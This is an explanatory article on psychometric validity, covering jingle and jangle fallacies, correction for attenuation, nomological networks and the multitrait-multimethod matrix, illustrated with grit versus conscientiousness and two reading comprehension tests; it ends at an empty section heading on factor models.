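# Testing whether two measures capture one construct: nomological networks, the multitrait-multimethod matrix and discriminant validity tests

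## The two naming errors and the correlations that would reveal them

Psychologists study attributes that they can't observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence, conscientiousness and reading comprehension. They infer each one from behaviour, usually from answers to a questionnaire or performance on a test, and psychometrics is the field that studies how far such inferences hold. The inferred attribute is called a construct, and the questionnaire, test or rating that yields the scores is called a measure. Because a measure's author chooses its name and researchers can't check that name against the construct directly, it can mislead them in two ways. They may assume that two things are the same because they share a name (the jingle fallacy), or that two things differ because their names differ (the jangle fallacy).

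*Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "jingle" to Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement and "jangle" to Truman Kelley's 1927 book on interpreting educational tests. Kelley's example of a jangle was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement".

A test's name is weak evidence of what the test measures. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, imagines an extroversion test whose author defines an extrovert as someone who speaks loudly and asks only about that. The test measures what its author says it measures, but a company that used it to pick salespeople would probably be disappointed. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's database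 of tests, most of which researchers rarely use. A jingle leads readers to pool findings about different attributes, while a jangle leads separate groups of researchers to study one attribute without using each other's results.

### One pair of scales for each error

Reading comprehension tests are a likely example of the jingle fallacy. Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, gave 91 students and staff at the University of Southampton two well-known comprehension tests. In the Nelson-Denny Reading Test, people silently read non-fiction passages and answer multiple-choice questions. In the comprehension part of the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test (WIAT-II), they read stories, factual texts and single sentences, some of them aloud, and answer an examiner's spoken questions. Someone who saw the tests in separate papers would naturally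 assume that they measured the same ability.

The scores correlated .22. Correlations run from −1 to 1. At 0, two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and at 1 they fall exactly on a rising straight line. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that two measures have in common, here about 5%. Members of the same group had found correlations of .21 and .15 in two earlier studies. This pair has very little convergent validity, the psychometric term for agreement between different measures of the same construct.

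Grit is the most common example of a suspected jangle. The psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced it as perseverance of effort and consistency of interest, and presented it as distinct from conscientiousness, the long-established trait of being organised, productive and responsible. Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, gave about 1,200 German adults short scales for both. The perseverance scale includes the item "I am a hard worker", and the productiveness scale, which covers part of conscientiousness, includes "I am someone who is efficient, gets things done". Probably few people would agree with one and reject the other.

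To justify its separate name, the perseverance scale needs discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of supposedly different constructs do not correlate so highly that they measure one thing. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, add that this correlation should be judged after correcting for measurement error.

### What random error does to a correlation

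A person who fills in the same questionnaire twice rarely gets the same score, because mood, lucky guesses and misread questions push scores up or down at random. In the standard model, each observed score is a stable part plus random error, and a measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the stable part. With a reliability of .70, 70% of the variance is stable and 30% is random error. Researchers commonly estimate reliability from how strongly the items within a measure correlate, using statistics such as Cronbach's alpha and omega.

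Noise in one measure has nothing to do with noise in another, so it adds nothing to what the two measures share. It does widen the spread of each set of scores. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the spread, which means that random error always pulls it towards zero:

observed correlation = error-free correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Turning this round gives the correction for attenuation:

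corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two measures of the same construct each have a reliability of .70. If each has a variance of 100, then 70 comes from the construct and 30 from noise. The measures share only the 70, and each has a standard deviation of 10, so their expected correlation is 70 ÷ (10 × 10), or .70. Dividing this by √(.70 × .70) corrects for the noise and gives 1.00. A researcher who only squared the .70 would find 49% shared variance and might well conclude that about half of what the new scale captures is new, when the unshared half is due to noise. A jangle can therefore pass for two distinct constructs, and a reliability of .70 is not unusually poor for a short questionnaire.

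The perseverance scale from the grit measure was less reliable than that, at .57, and the productiveness scale had a reliability of .73. Schmidt and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the items instead of applying the formula, and estimated a factor correlation of .94. This is the correlation between the two unobserved variables behind the scales, and it is likewise free of random error. Applying the formula in reverse gives a raw-score correlation of about .61 (.94 × √(.57 × .73)). The two scales therefore share about 37% of their variance before random error is removed and 88% after. At 37%, perseverance looks related to productiveness but distinct from it, whereas at 88% it looks like a duplicate.

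Random error cannot account for the low correlation between the reading tests. Both tests were fairly unreliable in this sample, with alphas of .75 for the Nelson-Denny and .62 for the WIAT-II, but correcting the correlation of .22 for that unreliability raises it to only .32 (.22 ÷ √(.75 × .62)). The sample was small, at 91 people, so the 95% confidence interval around the raw correlation runs from about .01 to .41. Even the top of that range corrects to only about .60.

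The corrected correlation depends on the reliability estimates, so errors in them can change the conclusion. Suppose two scales correlate .60. If both have a reliability of .80, the corrected correlation is .75, and most researchers would accept two constructs. If both reliabilities are .70, it is .86. If both are .60, it is 1.00, and the two scales are indistinguishable. Alpha tends to be too low when some items reflect the construct much better than others, which makes the corrected correlation too high, sometimes above 1. Alpha can also be too high because it doesn't account for day-to-day changes in a person's answers.

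Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Lee and colleagues note that the published reliabilities for their two tests lie between .89 and .98, well above what they found among university readers. Using the published values would have given a corrected correlation of no more than .24. The correction should use reliabilities from the sample that produced the correlation. Even then, it doesn't account for the narrower range of reading ability at a university than in the general public, which lowers correlations. The .32 is therefore probably somewhat too low as an estimate for adults in general.

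Despite these problems, a flawed correction is usually better than none, and none is common. Rönkkö and Cho went through three leading journals of organisational research for 2013 to 2016 and tallied how authors had assessed discriminant validity. Eighteen articles relied on correlations between raw scale scores. Two used the corrected correlation. (Many others compared factor models, which deal with random error by another route.)

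### What each error predicts

Researchers can check how strongly two measures correlate with each other and how each correlates with other variables. If both measure the same attribute, any variable that correlates with one should correlate about equally with the other.

| | Jingle fallacy | Jangle fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the two measures | Same | Different |
| Correlation with each other, after correction | Weak | Near 1 |
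| Relations with other variables | May differ | Alike |
| Likely case | Two tests of "reading comprehension" | Grit-perseverance and productiveness |

A jangle takes more evidence to establish than a jingle. Either a weak corrected correlation or clearly different relations with other variables is enough to show a jingle. Showing a jangle requires both a high corrected correlation and similar relations with other variables, because two measures can correlate very highly and still relate differently to a third variable.

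The grit evidence on the second sign mostly agrees with the evidence on the first. Schmidt and colleagues related their scales to age, education, income, life satisfaction, health and two kinds of intelligence, and found that the grit and conscientiousness scales had correlations similar in direction and size. However, *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* describes grit as hardly different from the industrious side of conscientiousness, but reports that it still predicted career success after conscientiousness was taken into account. If the two were the same construct and were measured without error, grit would not have improved the prediction.

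The jangle charge applies to grit's perseverance scale rather than to grit as a whole. Consistency of interest, the other half of the construct, correlated between .41 and .81 with the three conscientiousness scales, and Schmidt and colleagues judged that it captured something distinct. Credé and colleagues' meta-analysis of 88 samples, *Much ado about grit* (2017), found a correlation of .84 between overall grit and conscientiousness.

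The reading evidence on this second sign is more mixed than the low correlation would suggest. Lee and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read passages followed by easier or harder questions. Nelson-Denny scores predicted how readers changed their pace over the session and with the difficulty of the questions, and WIAT-II scores did not. But they fitted a separate model for each test, and finding a significant result for only one test does not establish that the two differ. The WIAT-II was also the noisier test, which by itself would weaken its correlations with other measures. It nevertheless had the higher correlation with accuracy in answering the questions, .22 against .11. The case for a jingle rests mainly on the weak correlation between the tests, which three studies have now found.

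Jingles generally get less attention than jangles. *Beyond redundancy*, a 2026 article on the growing number of constructs, attributes this to the available tools, since factor analysis and discriminant validity tests are well suited to finding redundancy. Another, simpler reason may be that a researcher who proposes a new scale has to show reviewers that it differs from the old ones, whereas two scales with the same name may never appear in the same study.

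### Why one correlation cannot settle it

If a study reports only that two scales correlate .60, the scales may measure a single construct, with a reliability of .60 each, or two constructs that correlate .75, with a reliability of .80 each. The constructs may also be only loosely related, with some of the .60 coming from people filling in both scales in the same way, since a shared method usually raises a correlation. Item wording can have a similar effect. *What are we really measuring?*, another 2026 article, argues that items may group together because they share vocabulary, whatever the psychology behind them.

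Correcting for random error rules out only some of these possibilities, because plainly distinct attributes can still correlate. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but height and weight are different attributes. Such correlations are close to the rule in psychology. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". Even a perfect correlation does not prove identity. Mass and weight correlate almost exactly 1 on the surface of the Earth, but an object taken to the Moon keeps its mass and weighs less. Kelley's own pair, intelligence and achievement, raises the same difficulty. If children who reason well also learn more at school, the two could correlate very highly and still be distinct attributes, one of which helps to produce the other.

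Correlations come from measures rather than constructs, and Rönkkö and Cho insist that discriminant validity is also a property of measures. Duckworth and colleagues distinguish grit by its emphasis on long-term stamina, but the item "I am a hard worker" does not mention the long term. The .94 correlation therefore shows that these two scales fail to separate perseverance from productiveness, but not whether a better scale could. A critic of grit may reply that whoever proposes a new construct must produce that scale. That seems fair, but it is different from showing that the construct does not exist.

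Blötner treats both fallacies as matters of degree, with weak, moderate or strong evidence for each, which is sensible given the facts above. Researchers disagree about how close to 1 a correlation can be before two measures no longer count as distinct, and that dispute belongs with the formal tests of discriminant validity. Going beyond a single correlation requires more data. The nomological network adds other variables, so that a researcher can compare what two measures predict. The multitrait-multimethod matrix adds further methods of measuring each attribute. The later discriminant validity tests use the individual items to estimate how far the correlation between two constructs falls short of 1.

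## Nomological networks: comparing what two measures predict

In the early 1950s psychologists usually validated a test against a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as the standard. For example, a publisher could check a multiple-choice spelling test by seeing whether pupils who scored well on it also spelled well from dictation. Traits such as anxiety have no such accepted standard. This problem came up in an American Psychological Association committee that was drafting recommendations for test publishers. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), proposed a way around it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

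They imagine a researcher who wants to know whether counting the dots in a drawing test is a sign of compulsive rigidity, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test.

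Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a nomological network. These laws can link constructs to each other, constructs to observations, or observations to each other. They may be statistical, as most laws in psychology are. At least some must involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the construct. Adding a construct or relation is justified if it yields predictions that hold, or if it lets researchers predict the same observations with fewer laws. By that rule, adding a second construct with exactly the same relations as the first is not justified, which is the argument against a jangle.

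### From a network to a procedure

In another invented example, a test called X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If X's author claims only that it predicts sweating, the correlation settles the matter. If the author claims that X measures anxiety proneness, a critic can reply that it might measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. The two interpretations lead to different expectations about other variables:

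| Outside variable | If X measures anxiety proneness | If X measures academic aspiration | Correlation with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating after a failed exam | Positive | Positive | .50 |
| Peers' ratings of tenseness | Positive | Weak, if any | .45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under electric shock | Positive | Weak, if any | .55 |
| Taylor scale (an anxiety questionnaire) | Positive | Weak, if any | .68 |
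| Social class and vocational aim | Near zero | Positive | Negligible |

Both interpretations predict the sweating result, so it can't distinguish between them. The negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim are the strongest evidence against interpreting X as academic aspiration. Average scores on X are highest among patients with an anxiety state, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis and psychopathic patients, which is roughly the order a theory of anxiety would suggest.

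The same reasoning works for a pair of measures that a researcher suspects of a jingle or a jangle:

1. Before seeing the data, write down how each construct should relate to a set of outside variables. Include some on which the constructs should differ and some on which they should agree.
2. Decide how large a difference between two correlations would matter.
3. Give both measures to the same people and collect the outside variables, preferably not all by questionnaire.
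4. Compare the two profiles of correlations, and check how strongly the measures correlate with each other.

Many studies predict only that both measures will correlate positively with an outcome, which is a very weak test of whether they differ. Blötner recommends predicting which measure will correlate more strongly, and gives the example of everyday sadism and subclinical psychopathy. Violence and dominance are central to sadism but only two of many features of psychopathy, so sadism scales should correlate more strongly with aggression than psychopathy scales do. Blötner and Mokros found similar correlations for the two, which suggested a jangle.

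The outside variables should also be diverse. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale for "psychopathic deviate" personality on which hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as did pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Few rival constructs would predict all of these results. Correlations with ten questionnaires about neighbouring traits would be a much weaker test, because almost any measure of the same general kind would produce them.

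### One name with two networks, two names with one

To show how a jingle arises, Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. The first means overt assault, while the second includes repressed hostility. If a test picked out people who never hit anyone but tell violent stories about ambiguous pictures, this evidence would convince the second person that the test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Two scales built on these definitions would share a name, but only the scale for overt assault should correlate strongly with a record of fights.

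If the results come out that way, the researcher can split the construct and name each part. Cronbach and Meehl allow this when a prediction fails, but they require new data to test the revised version. Without that rule, a researcher could keep dividing a construct until it fitted the sample in which the prediction failed.

Self-regulation may need such a split. Mazza (2021) gave 522 people 23 questionnaires and 37 cognitive tasks from different fields, all supposed to measure self-regulation or something close to it. Correlations between questionnaire scores and task scores averaged .049. The study also covered health and substance use, the kind of outside variables needed to compare networks. However, the tasks correlated less with each other than the questionnaires did, so the low average correlation may be partly due to poor tasks rather than a second construct.

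For jangles, the relevant principle is that very different operations measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no single instrument could measure both, because the theory of heat connects the two readings to one quantity. Two psychological measures could likewise turn out to reflect one construct even if no study had ever given both to the same people. Physics has a much better theory to support such an identification, though, and Cronbach and Meehl say that confidence in it depends on how well the evidence supports that part of the network.

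### Putting numbers on the comparison

Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could rarely state exactly how much of a test's variance comes from its construct, but could set bounds on the amount. Suppose that a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. At least 16% (.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is then irrelevant, so at most 84% can come from creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a practical problem that demands some creativity, the lower bound for creativity's share is about 36% (.60 squared). This bound is tentative because the test and the problem may also share something other than creativity.

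Creativity alone would produce a correlation of only .36 between two creativity tests at the bottom of the 36% to 84% range, even after correction for random error, and .84 between two at the top. A modest correlation between tests with the same name is therefore not enough to show a jingle, because both tests may measure the construct rather badly.

Gonzalez, MacKinnon and Muniz (2020), in *Extrinsic Convergent Validity Evidence to Prevent Jingle and Jangle Fallacies*, turned the comparison of profiles into a statistical test. Two measures have extrinsic convergent validity if they correlate about equally with outside variables. For each variable, the researcher tests whether the two correlations differ. Because both correlations come from the same people, the test accounts for the correlation between the measures.

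In a small sample, a nonsignificant difference between two correlations does not show that they are equal. Blötner gives the example of two measures that correlate .40 with each other, and .10 and .30 with an outcome. With 100 people this difference is not significant (p = .06), yet its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.01 to .40. To claim that the correlations are equal, a researcher needs an interval that lies wholly within the range of differences too small to matter. Detecting a difference between correlations of .10 and .20 takes far more people than most validation studies recruit. In Blötner's simulations, 500 were too few and 950 were enough. Very large samples create the opposite problem, since with 4,000 people even correlations of .10 and .12 can differ significantly.

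Two measures of the same construct can also correlate differently with an outcome because one is less reliable. If the construct's error-free correlation with the outcome is .40, a measure with a reliability of .90 will correlate about .38 with the outcome, and a measure with a reliability of .50 will correlate only about .28. Correcting for attenuation removes this gap.

Blötner and others use the double-entry intraclass correlation to summarise how closely two measures' correlations with a whole set of outside variables match. The researcher lists one measure's correlations beside the other's, enters every pair again with the columns swapped, and correlates the two columns. For example, one measure might correlate .10, .20, .30 and .40 with four variables, and the other .30, .40, .50 and .60. An ordinary correlation between these profiles is 1, because the two sets rise by the same amounts.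 The double-entry version is .11, because it is also affected by the difference in level.

Nobody has a good answer to how high this index must be. The psychologists Lawson and Robins suggested .60 as a sign of equivalence, while several studies of suspected jangles used about .90. Blötner objects that questionnaires can pass .60 just because they share a method, and proposes a cutoff of 1 minus the share of outside variables on which the measures differ significantly. With five differences among 20 variables, the cutoff is .75. Oddly, each further difference a researcher detects lowers the cutoff for calling the measures the same. It is probably better to report the index and the individual differences, and argue from those.

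Equal correlations with outside variables are not enough to show a jangle. Suppose that two measures each correlate .40 with job performance but only .20 with each other, as conscientiousness and intelligence easily could. Each accounts for 16% of the variance in performance, but together they account for about 27%, so most of the variance that each explains is not explained by the other. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that replacing an old test with a new one is safe only if almost no reliable variance in either test is independent of the other.

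### What grit adds to conscientiousness

In an interview about the meta-analysis *Much ado about grit*, Marcus Credé called grit "a new label slapped on an existing variable". But the paper's corrected correlation of .84 between grit and conscientiousness leaves about 29% of the error-free variance unshared. Grit could therefore still predict something that conscientiousness does not, so whether grit is a jangle, an existing construct under a new name, depends heavily on what the two measures predict.

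Grit alone is a modest predictor of success. In *Grit* (2007), Duckworth and colleagues reported that it accounted for an average of 4% of the variance in outcomes such as university grades and staying on at the West Point military academy, which corresponds to a correlation of .20. They also found that it improved prediction beyond conscientiousness. In their meta-analysis, *Much ado about grit*, Credé and colleagues found a correlation of .18 with academic success. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the meta-analysis concluded that neither overall grit nor consistency of interest improved the prediction of academic performance. It also found that perseverance of effort did improve prediction, even after controlling for conscientiousness.

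Duckworth replied in NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016) that she preferred to think of grit as "a member of the conscientiousness family" with predictive power of its own. She accepted that its effects were small to medium and said she was thinking of revising the scale's questions about passion. She thereby gave up much of the claim that grit is a separate trait, and what remains of that claim depends on grit improving prediction.

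Two noisy measures of one construct usually predict an outcome better than one does, so improved prediction is weaker evidence of a second construct than it seems. If two scales measure the same thing, each with a reliability of .70, and each correlates .20 with grades, one scale accounts for 4.0% of the variance in grades and both together account for 4.7%. The second scale adds 0.7 percentage points by averaging out some of the noise. With about 520 people, this gain has an even chance of reaching statistical significance, and researchers could then report that the second scale predicts grades "over and above" the first.

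A broad measure of conscientiousness includes orderliness, which may matter little for grades, so a scale that asks only about hard work could predict grades better without measuring anything new. Schmidt and colleagues point out that most studies of what grit adds have used short, overall measures of conscientiousness. A fairer test would compare perseverance with a long and reliable measure of productiveness.

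Their own data suggest that perseverance would gain little. Besides the factor correlation of .94, they estimated the relationship between perseverance and productiveness after removing what each shares with orderliness, and got .95. They had decided in advance that two facets would count as distinct below .95, so this estimate is at the cutoff. Perseverance and productiveness are probably the same construct. Consistency of interest, the other half of grit, is more distinct but predicts less.

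### Screening scales by their wording

Researchers studied grit and conscientiousness together because somebody suspected an overlap. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, searched automatically for measures that might overlap. They took 459 scales, with 4,452 items, from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection. A language model turned each item into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that items with similar meanings had similar lists. They averaged the lists for each scale's items to get one list per scale, and also used the model to produce lists for 277 construct names.

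A candidate jingle was a pair of scales with similar names and dissimilar items, and a candidate jangle was the reverse. Wulff and Mata found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles. (They also give a total of 540, which does not match.) In one jingle, both scales were called "orderliness", though one had items about cleanliness, such as "leave a mess in my room", and the other had items about tradition, such as "dislike routine". But only 5.9% of the candidate jingles paired scales that were nominally for the same construct. Most had names that were only similar, such as "friendliness" and "amiability", and few researchers would pool those without checking.

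The counts depend on how similar two scales must be to be treated as the same. Wulff and Mata set their thresholds by assuming that the collection contains between 5 and 100 constructs, a choice they describe as arbitrary but principled. Shared items also explain many of the jangles, because two scales that contain the same items will correlate whatever those items measure. The paired scales shared 3.8 items on average, and a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale had seven in common.

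Similar wording does not prove that two scales measure one construct. In data not used to train the model, similarity between scales correlated .63 with the strength of their actual correlations, which leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. Wulff and Mata also ignored the sign of the correlations, so two scales that match closely may measure opposite ends of one dimension, such as neuroticism and emotional stability. The model compares questions, not the people who answer them, and answers to two similar questions could depend on different attributes. The method also cannot be applied to a maze test or a measure of sweating, which have no items to compare. It takes little effort, though, and can help researchers choose which pairs of measures to study properly.

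### Failed predictions and thin networks

When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. Jingle claims are ambiguous in the same way. Trafimow (2022), in *Construct Validity*, imagines an experiment meant to change one construct by changing another. Two measures are used for the outcome, and only one of them changes. The measure that stayed the same may reflect something else, despite its name. But the experiment may also have affected the other measure in an unintended way, in which case the theory could be false.

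Some critics find the approach circular, since researchers use a theory to support a measure and the measure to support the theory. Trafimow thinks the objection is not fatal because the predictions can fail. When one does, Cronbach and Meehl count the failure against the test if the theory has extensive and varied evidence behind it, and against the theory if the test has the better record. They admit that most of psychology falls between these two cases. Four years later, Campbell and Fiske argued that researchers should check their measures before using them to test theories.

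Cronbach and Meehl concede that a network with few established relations leaves the meaning of its constructs "underdetermined", and that nobody will know precisely what anxiety is until they know all the laws that involve it. They reply that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with jangles. Researchers usually suspect a jangle when a construct is new and its author has made the fewest predictions that could distinguish it from other constructs.

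Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity doesn't depend on the construct's place in a nomological network. Two measures reflect one construct if the same attribute produces both sets of scores, and matching correlations are only evidence of that. For example, mass and weight would have nearly the same correlations with other variables if every study took place on Earth, but they would still be different attributes.

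Cronbach and Meehl could answer that the laws of mass and weight also cover what happens on the Moon, so a fuller network would distinguish the two. They are also closer to the causal view than their talk of networks suggests. They define a construct as an attribute "assumed to be reflected in test performance", and they recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the scores partly reflect reading. But Borsboom and colleagues state the question behind jingle and jangle more clearly. A researcher who claims that two scales measure one thing should be able to say how that thing produces the answers to both, although the evidence will still be mostly correlations.

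Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl would have used structural equation models if these models had existed in 1955. In these models, a researcher specifies which unobserved variables influence which scores and estimates how strongly. Researchers could then report the share of a measure's variance that comes from the construct, instead of the usual vague statement that the measure "has construct validity". The few studies that used several methods estimated this share at about 30% to 50% for rating scales. Schimmack quotes the validity theorist Michael Kane's objection that most areas lack a theory strong enough for such work, but thinks that research on attitudes, personality and well-being has enough theory to begin.

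Schimmack's programme requires at least three independent methods of measuring each construct. If people's ratings of their own kindness correlate .40 with their friends' ratings of them, kindness might account for 40% of the variance in each, or for 80% in one and 20% in the other, since both splits would produce that correlation. A third method, such as observed behaviour, adds two more correlations, which allow the model to estimate all three shares. A second self-report questionnaire could not serve as the third method, because its correlation with the first could come from the way people describe themselves rather than from their kindness.

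## The multitrait-multimethod matrix: separating trait from method

Schmidt and colleagues measured both grit and conscientiousness by self-report, so part of the .94 correlation between perseverance and productiveness may be due to method variance. Method variance is systematic variation in scores that comes from how researchers measure something, not from what they measure. Correcting for random error doesn't remove it, because a habit such as describing oneself favourably affects scores consistently.

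Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit", a trait combined with a procedure that could also be used to measure other traits. Both affect the scores. They cite a 1920 paper in which Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63, which seemed far too high. Animal research has the same problem. In a 1937 study of rats, measures of hunger and thirst from an activity wheel correlated .87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest, but hunger measured in the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. A researcher who had only the wheel could have concluded that hunger and thirst were one drive.

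The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. With only one method, a researcher couldn't tell whether two traits correlate because they are similar or because their measures work in the same way. The second trait provides a baseline for judging how well the methods agree. For example, a correlation of .40 between two measures of honesty is weak evidence that both capture honesty if each also correlates .40 with measures of courtesy.

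### The regions of the matrix and the four criteria

One of the smallest matrices that Campbell and Fiske reprint comes from G. D. Mayo's 1956 study of 166 people. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and Mayo also had an objective measure of each trait.

| | Intelligence (peers) | Effort (peers) | Intelligence (objective) | Effort (objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (peers) | (.85) | | | |
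| Effort (peers) | .66 | (.84) | | |
| Intelligence (objective) | .46 | .29 | | |
| Effort (objective) | .46 | .40 | .10 | |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which are missing for the objective measures. Each region of the matrix has a name that depends on what the two measures share:

| Trait | Method | Name of the region | Mayo's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | .85, .84 |
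| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | .46, .40 |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | .66, .10 |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | .29, .46 |

Campbell and Fiske judge a matrix by four criteria. The first concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity.

1. Correlations in the validity diagonal should be significantly above zero and large enough to take seriously. A failure suggests a jingle, because measures with the same name disagree. Mayo's .46 and .40 pass.
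2. Each of these correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method. A failure suggests a jangle, because the different names don't correspond to a difference in the scores. Mayo's matrix fails: the objective measure of effort correlates .46 with peers' ratings of intelligence, but only .40 with their ratings of effort.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method. A failure may mean a jangle, but it may also mean strong method variance. Mayo's two peer ratings correlate .66 and the two objective measures only .10, so the ratings are probably at fault. Peers who think someone is clever may also tend to rate that person as hard-working.
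4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same within and across methods. If courtesy goes with honesty in peers' ratings but with shyness in self-ratings, the two kinds of rating may use "courtesy" for different things, which is a jingle. Mayo's matrix can't test this, since two traits are too few to form a pattern.

Few of the matrices Campbell and Fiske found did well by their criteria. One came from a 1934 book co-written by Truman Kelley, who had named the jangle fallacy. Schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78. Ratings of a trait correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

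The best data came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. The pattern of correlations among the traits was similar in the two sets of ratings (r = .84). Even here, self-rated assertiveness correlated .48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness and .46 with their ratings of assertiveness. A difference of .02 could easily be due to chance in a sample this size, but the ratings clearly did little to separate the two traits.

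### Social intelligence as a jangle

In 1936 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, published correlations between the parts of a social intelligence test and the parts of a mental alertness test, which had the usual content of an intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske arranged six of these subtests as a matrix, treating three kinds of task as the methods.

| Kind of task | Social intelligence subtest | Mental alertness subtest | Correlation between them |
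|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory for names and faces | Learning ability | .31 |
| Comprehension | Sense of humour | Comprehension | .48 |
| Vocabulary | Recognising mental states | Vocabulary | .47 |

If social intelligence were a separate ability, its three subtests should correlate more highly with one another than with the alertness subtests. They correlate .30, .23 and .31 with one another, an average of .28. Their correlations with the matching alertness subtests are all at least .31, and they correlate .33 on average even with alertness subtests of a different kind. For example, memory for names and faces correlates .30 with both sense of humour, another social intelligence subtest, and vocabulary, an alertness subtest.

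The alertness subtests correlate .48 on average with one another, compared with .28 among the social intelligence subtests and .33 across the two tests. A single ability would produce roughly this pattern if the social subtests measured it with more noise. This does not establish that the two abilities are identical, and without reliabilities the correlations cannot be corrected for measurement error. Campbell and Fiske conclude only that the data fail to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension, which is enough to reject the claim that the test measures something new.

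### Attitude to the boss as a jingle

Burwen and Campbell measured 57 people's attitudes to their father, their boss and their peers, once by interview and once with a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interview, attitudes to father and boss correlated .64, but attitudes to boss and peers correlated .76, even though peers have no authority. Attitudes to the boss measured by interview correlated −.10 with those measured by checklist. The .64 may therefore reflect some people's tendency to speak warmly of everyone in the interview, rather than a general attitude to authority.

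Random error alone does not explain the −.10 correlation. The checklist's reliability for the boss was only .34, but if the interview's reliability were .70, two measures of one attitude should still correlate about .49 (√(.34 × .70)). The 95% confidence interval around −.10 runs from about −.35 to .16. The checklist was even less reliable for the father (.24), yet it correlated .40 with the interview.

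When two methods disagree like this, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Perhaps neither method measures the trait adequately. One of them may measure something else, and its correlations with other traits may indicate what. Or the trait may not be a single thing, so that people's responses depend on the situation in which a researcher observes them. The first two explanations call for a better test, and the third calls for splitting the construct.

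The boss results suggest that the checklist is faulty, because it apparently didn't distinguish between boss and peers at all. Its scores for the two correlated .45, about as high as their reliabilities of .34 and .55 allow (√(.34 × .55) = .43).

### Choosing the methods, the rivals and the people

The methods should be as independent as possible. In a study by Borgatta, the same observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness (roughly, how many others they like) as part of one task, and the two ratings correlated at .84. When fellow participants provided both measures through separate tasks, the correlation was .47. Researchers who can't find fully independent methods can at least vary the situation, the scoring and the people who provide the information.

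Two clearly different methods are enough to show convergence, but discriminant validity is never complete, because a matrix can only show that a measure differs from the measures of other traits in it. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise would be easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but that the comparison with leadership is more important. Similarly, a matrix that separated grit from extraversion would not test the claim that grit is conscientiousness. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated, since any correlation between them across methods suggests that the methods overlap.

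The sample should cover the full range of every trait, because a matrix is especially hard to interpret if a narrow range lowers the correlations of some traits but not others. Unequal reliabilities also make a matrix hard to interpret. Suppose that, without random error, two methods would correlate .80 on the same trait, and two traits would correlate .60 within a method. If one method has a reliability of .90 and the other .50, the observed same-trait correlation is .54 (.80 × √(.90 × .50)). Within the more reliable method, the two traits also correlate .54 (.60 × .90). Because these correlations are equal, the method seems to matter as much as the trait, but they are equal only because one method is less reliable.

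Method variance is also Campbell and Fiske's reason for making these checks before testing a theory or filling in a nomological network. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates with B but not with C. A researcher who measures A and B by questionnaire, and C by observing behaviour, could get this result from method variance alone. That is a good reason to check the measures first, but the order can't be strict, because choosing the rival traits and deciding which should be unrelated already takes some theory.

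### What factor models add, and why they fail

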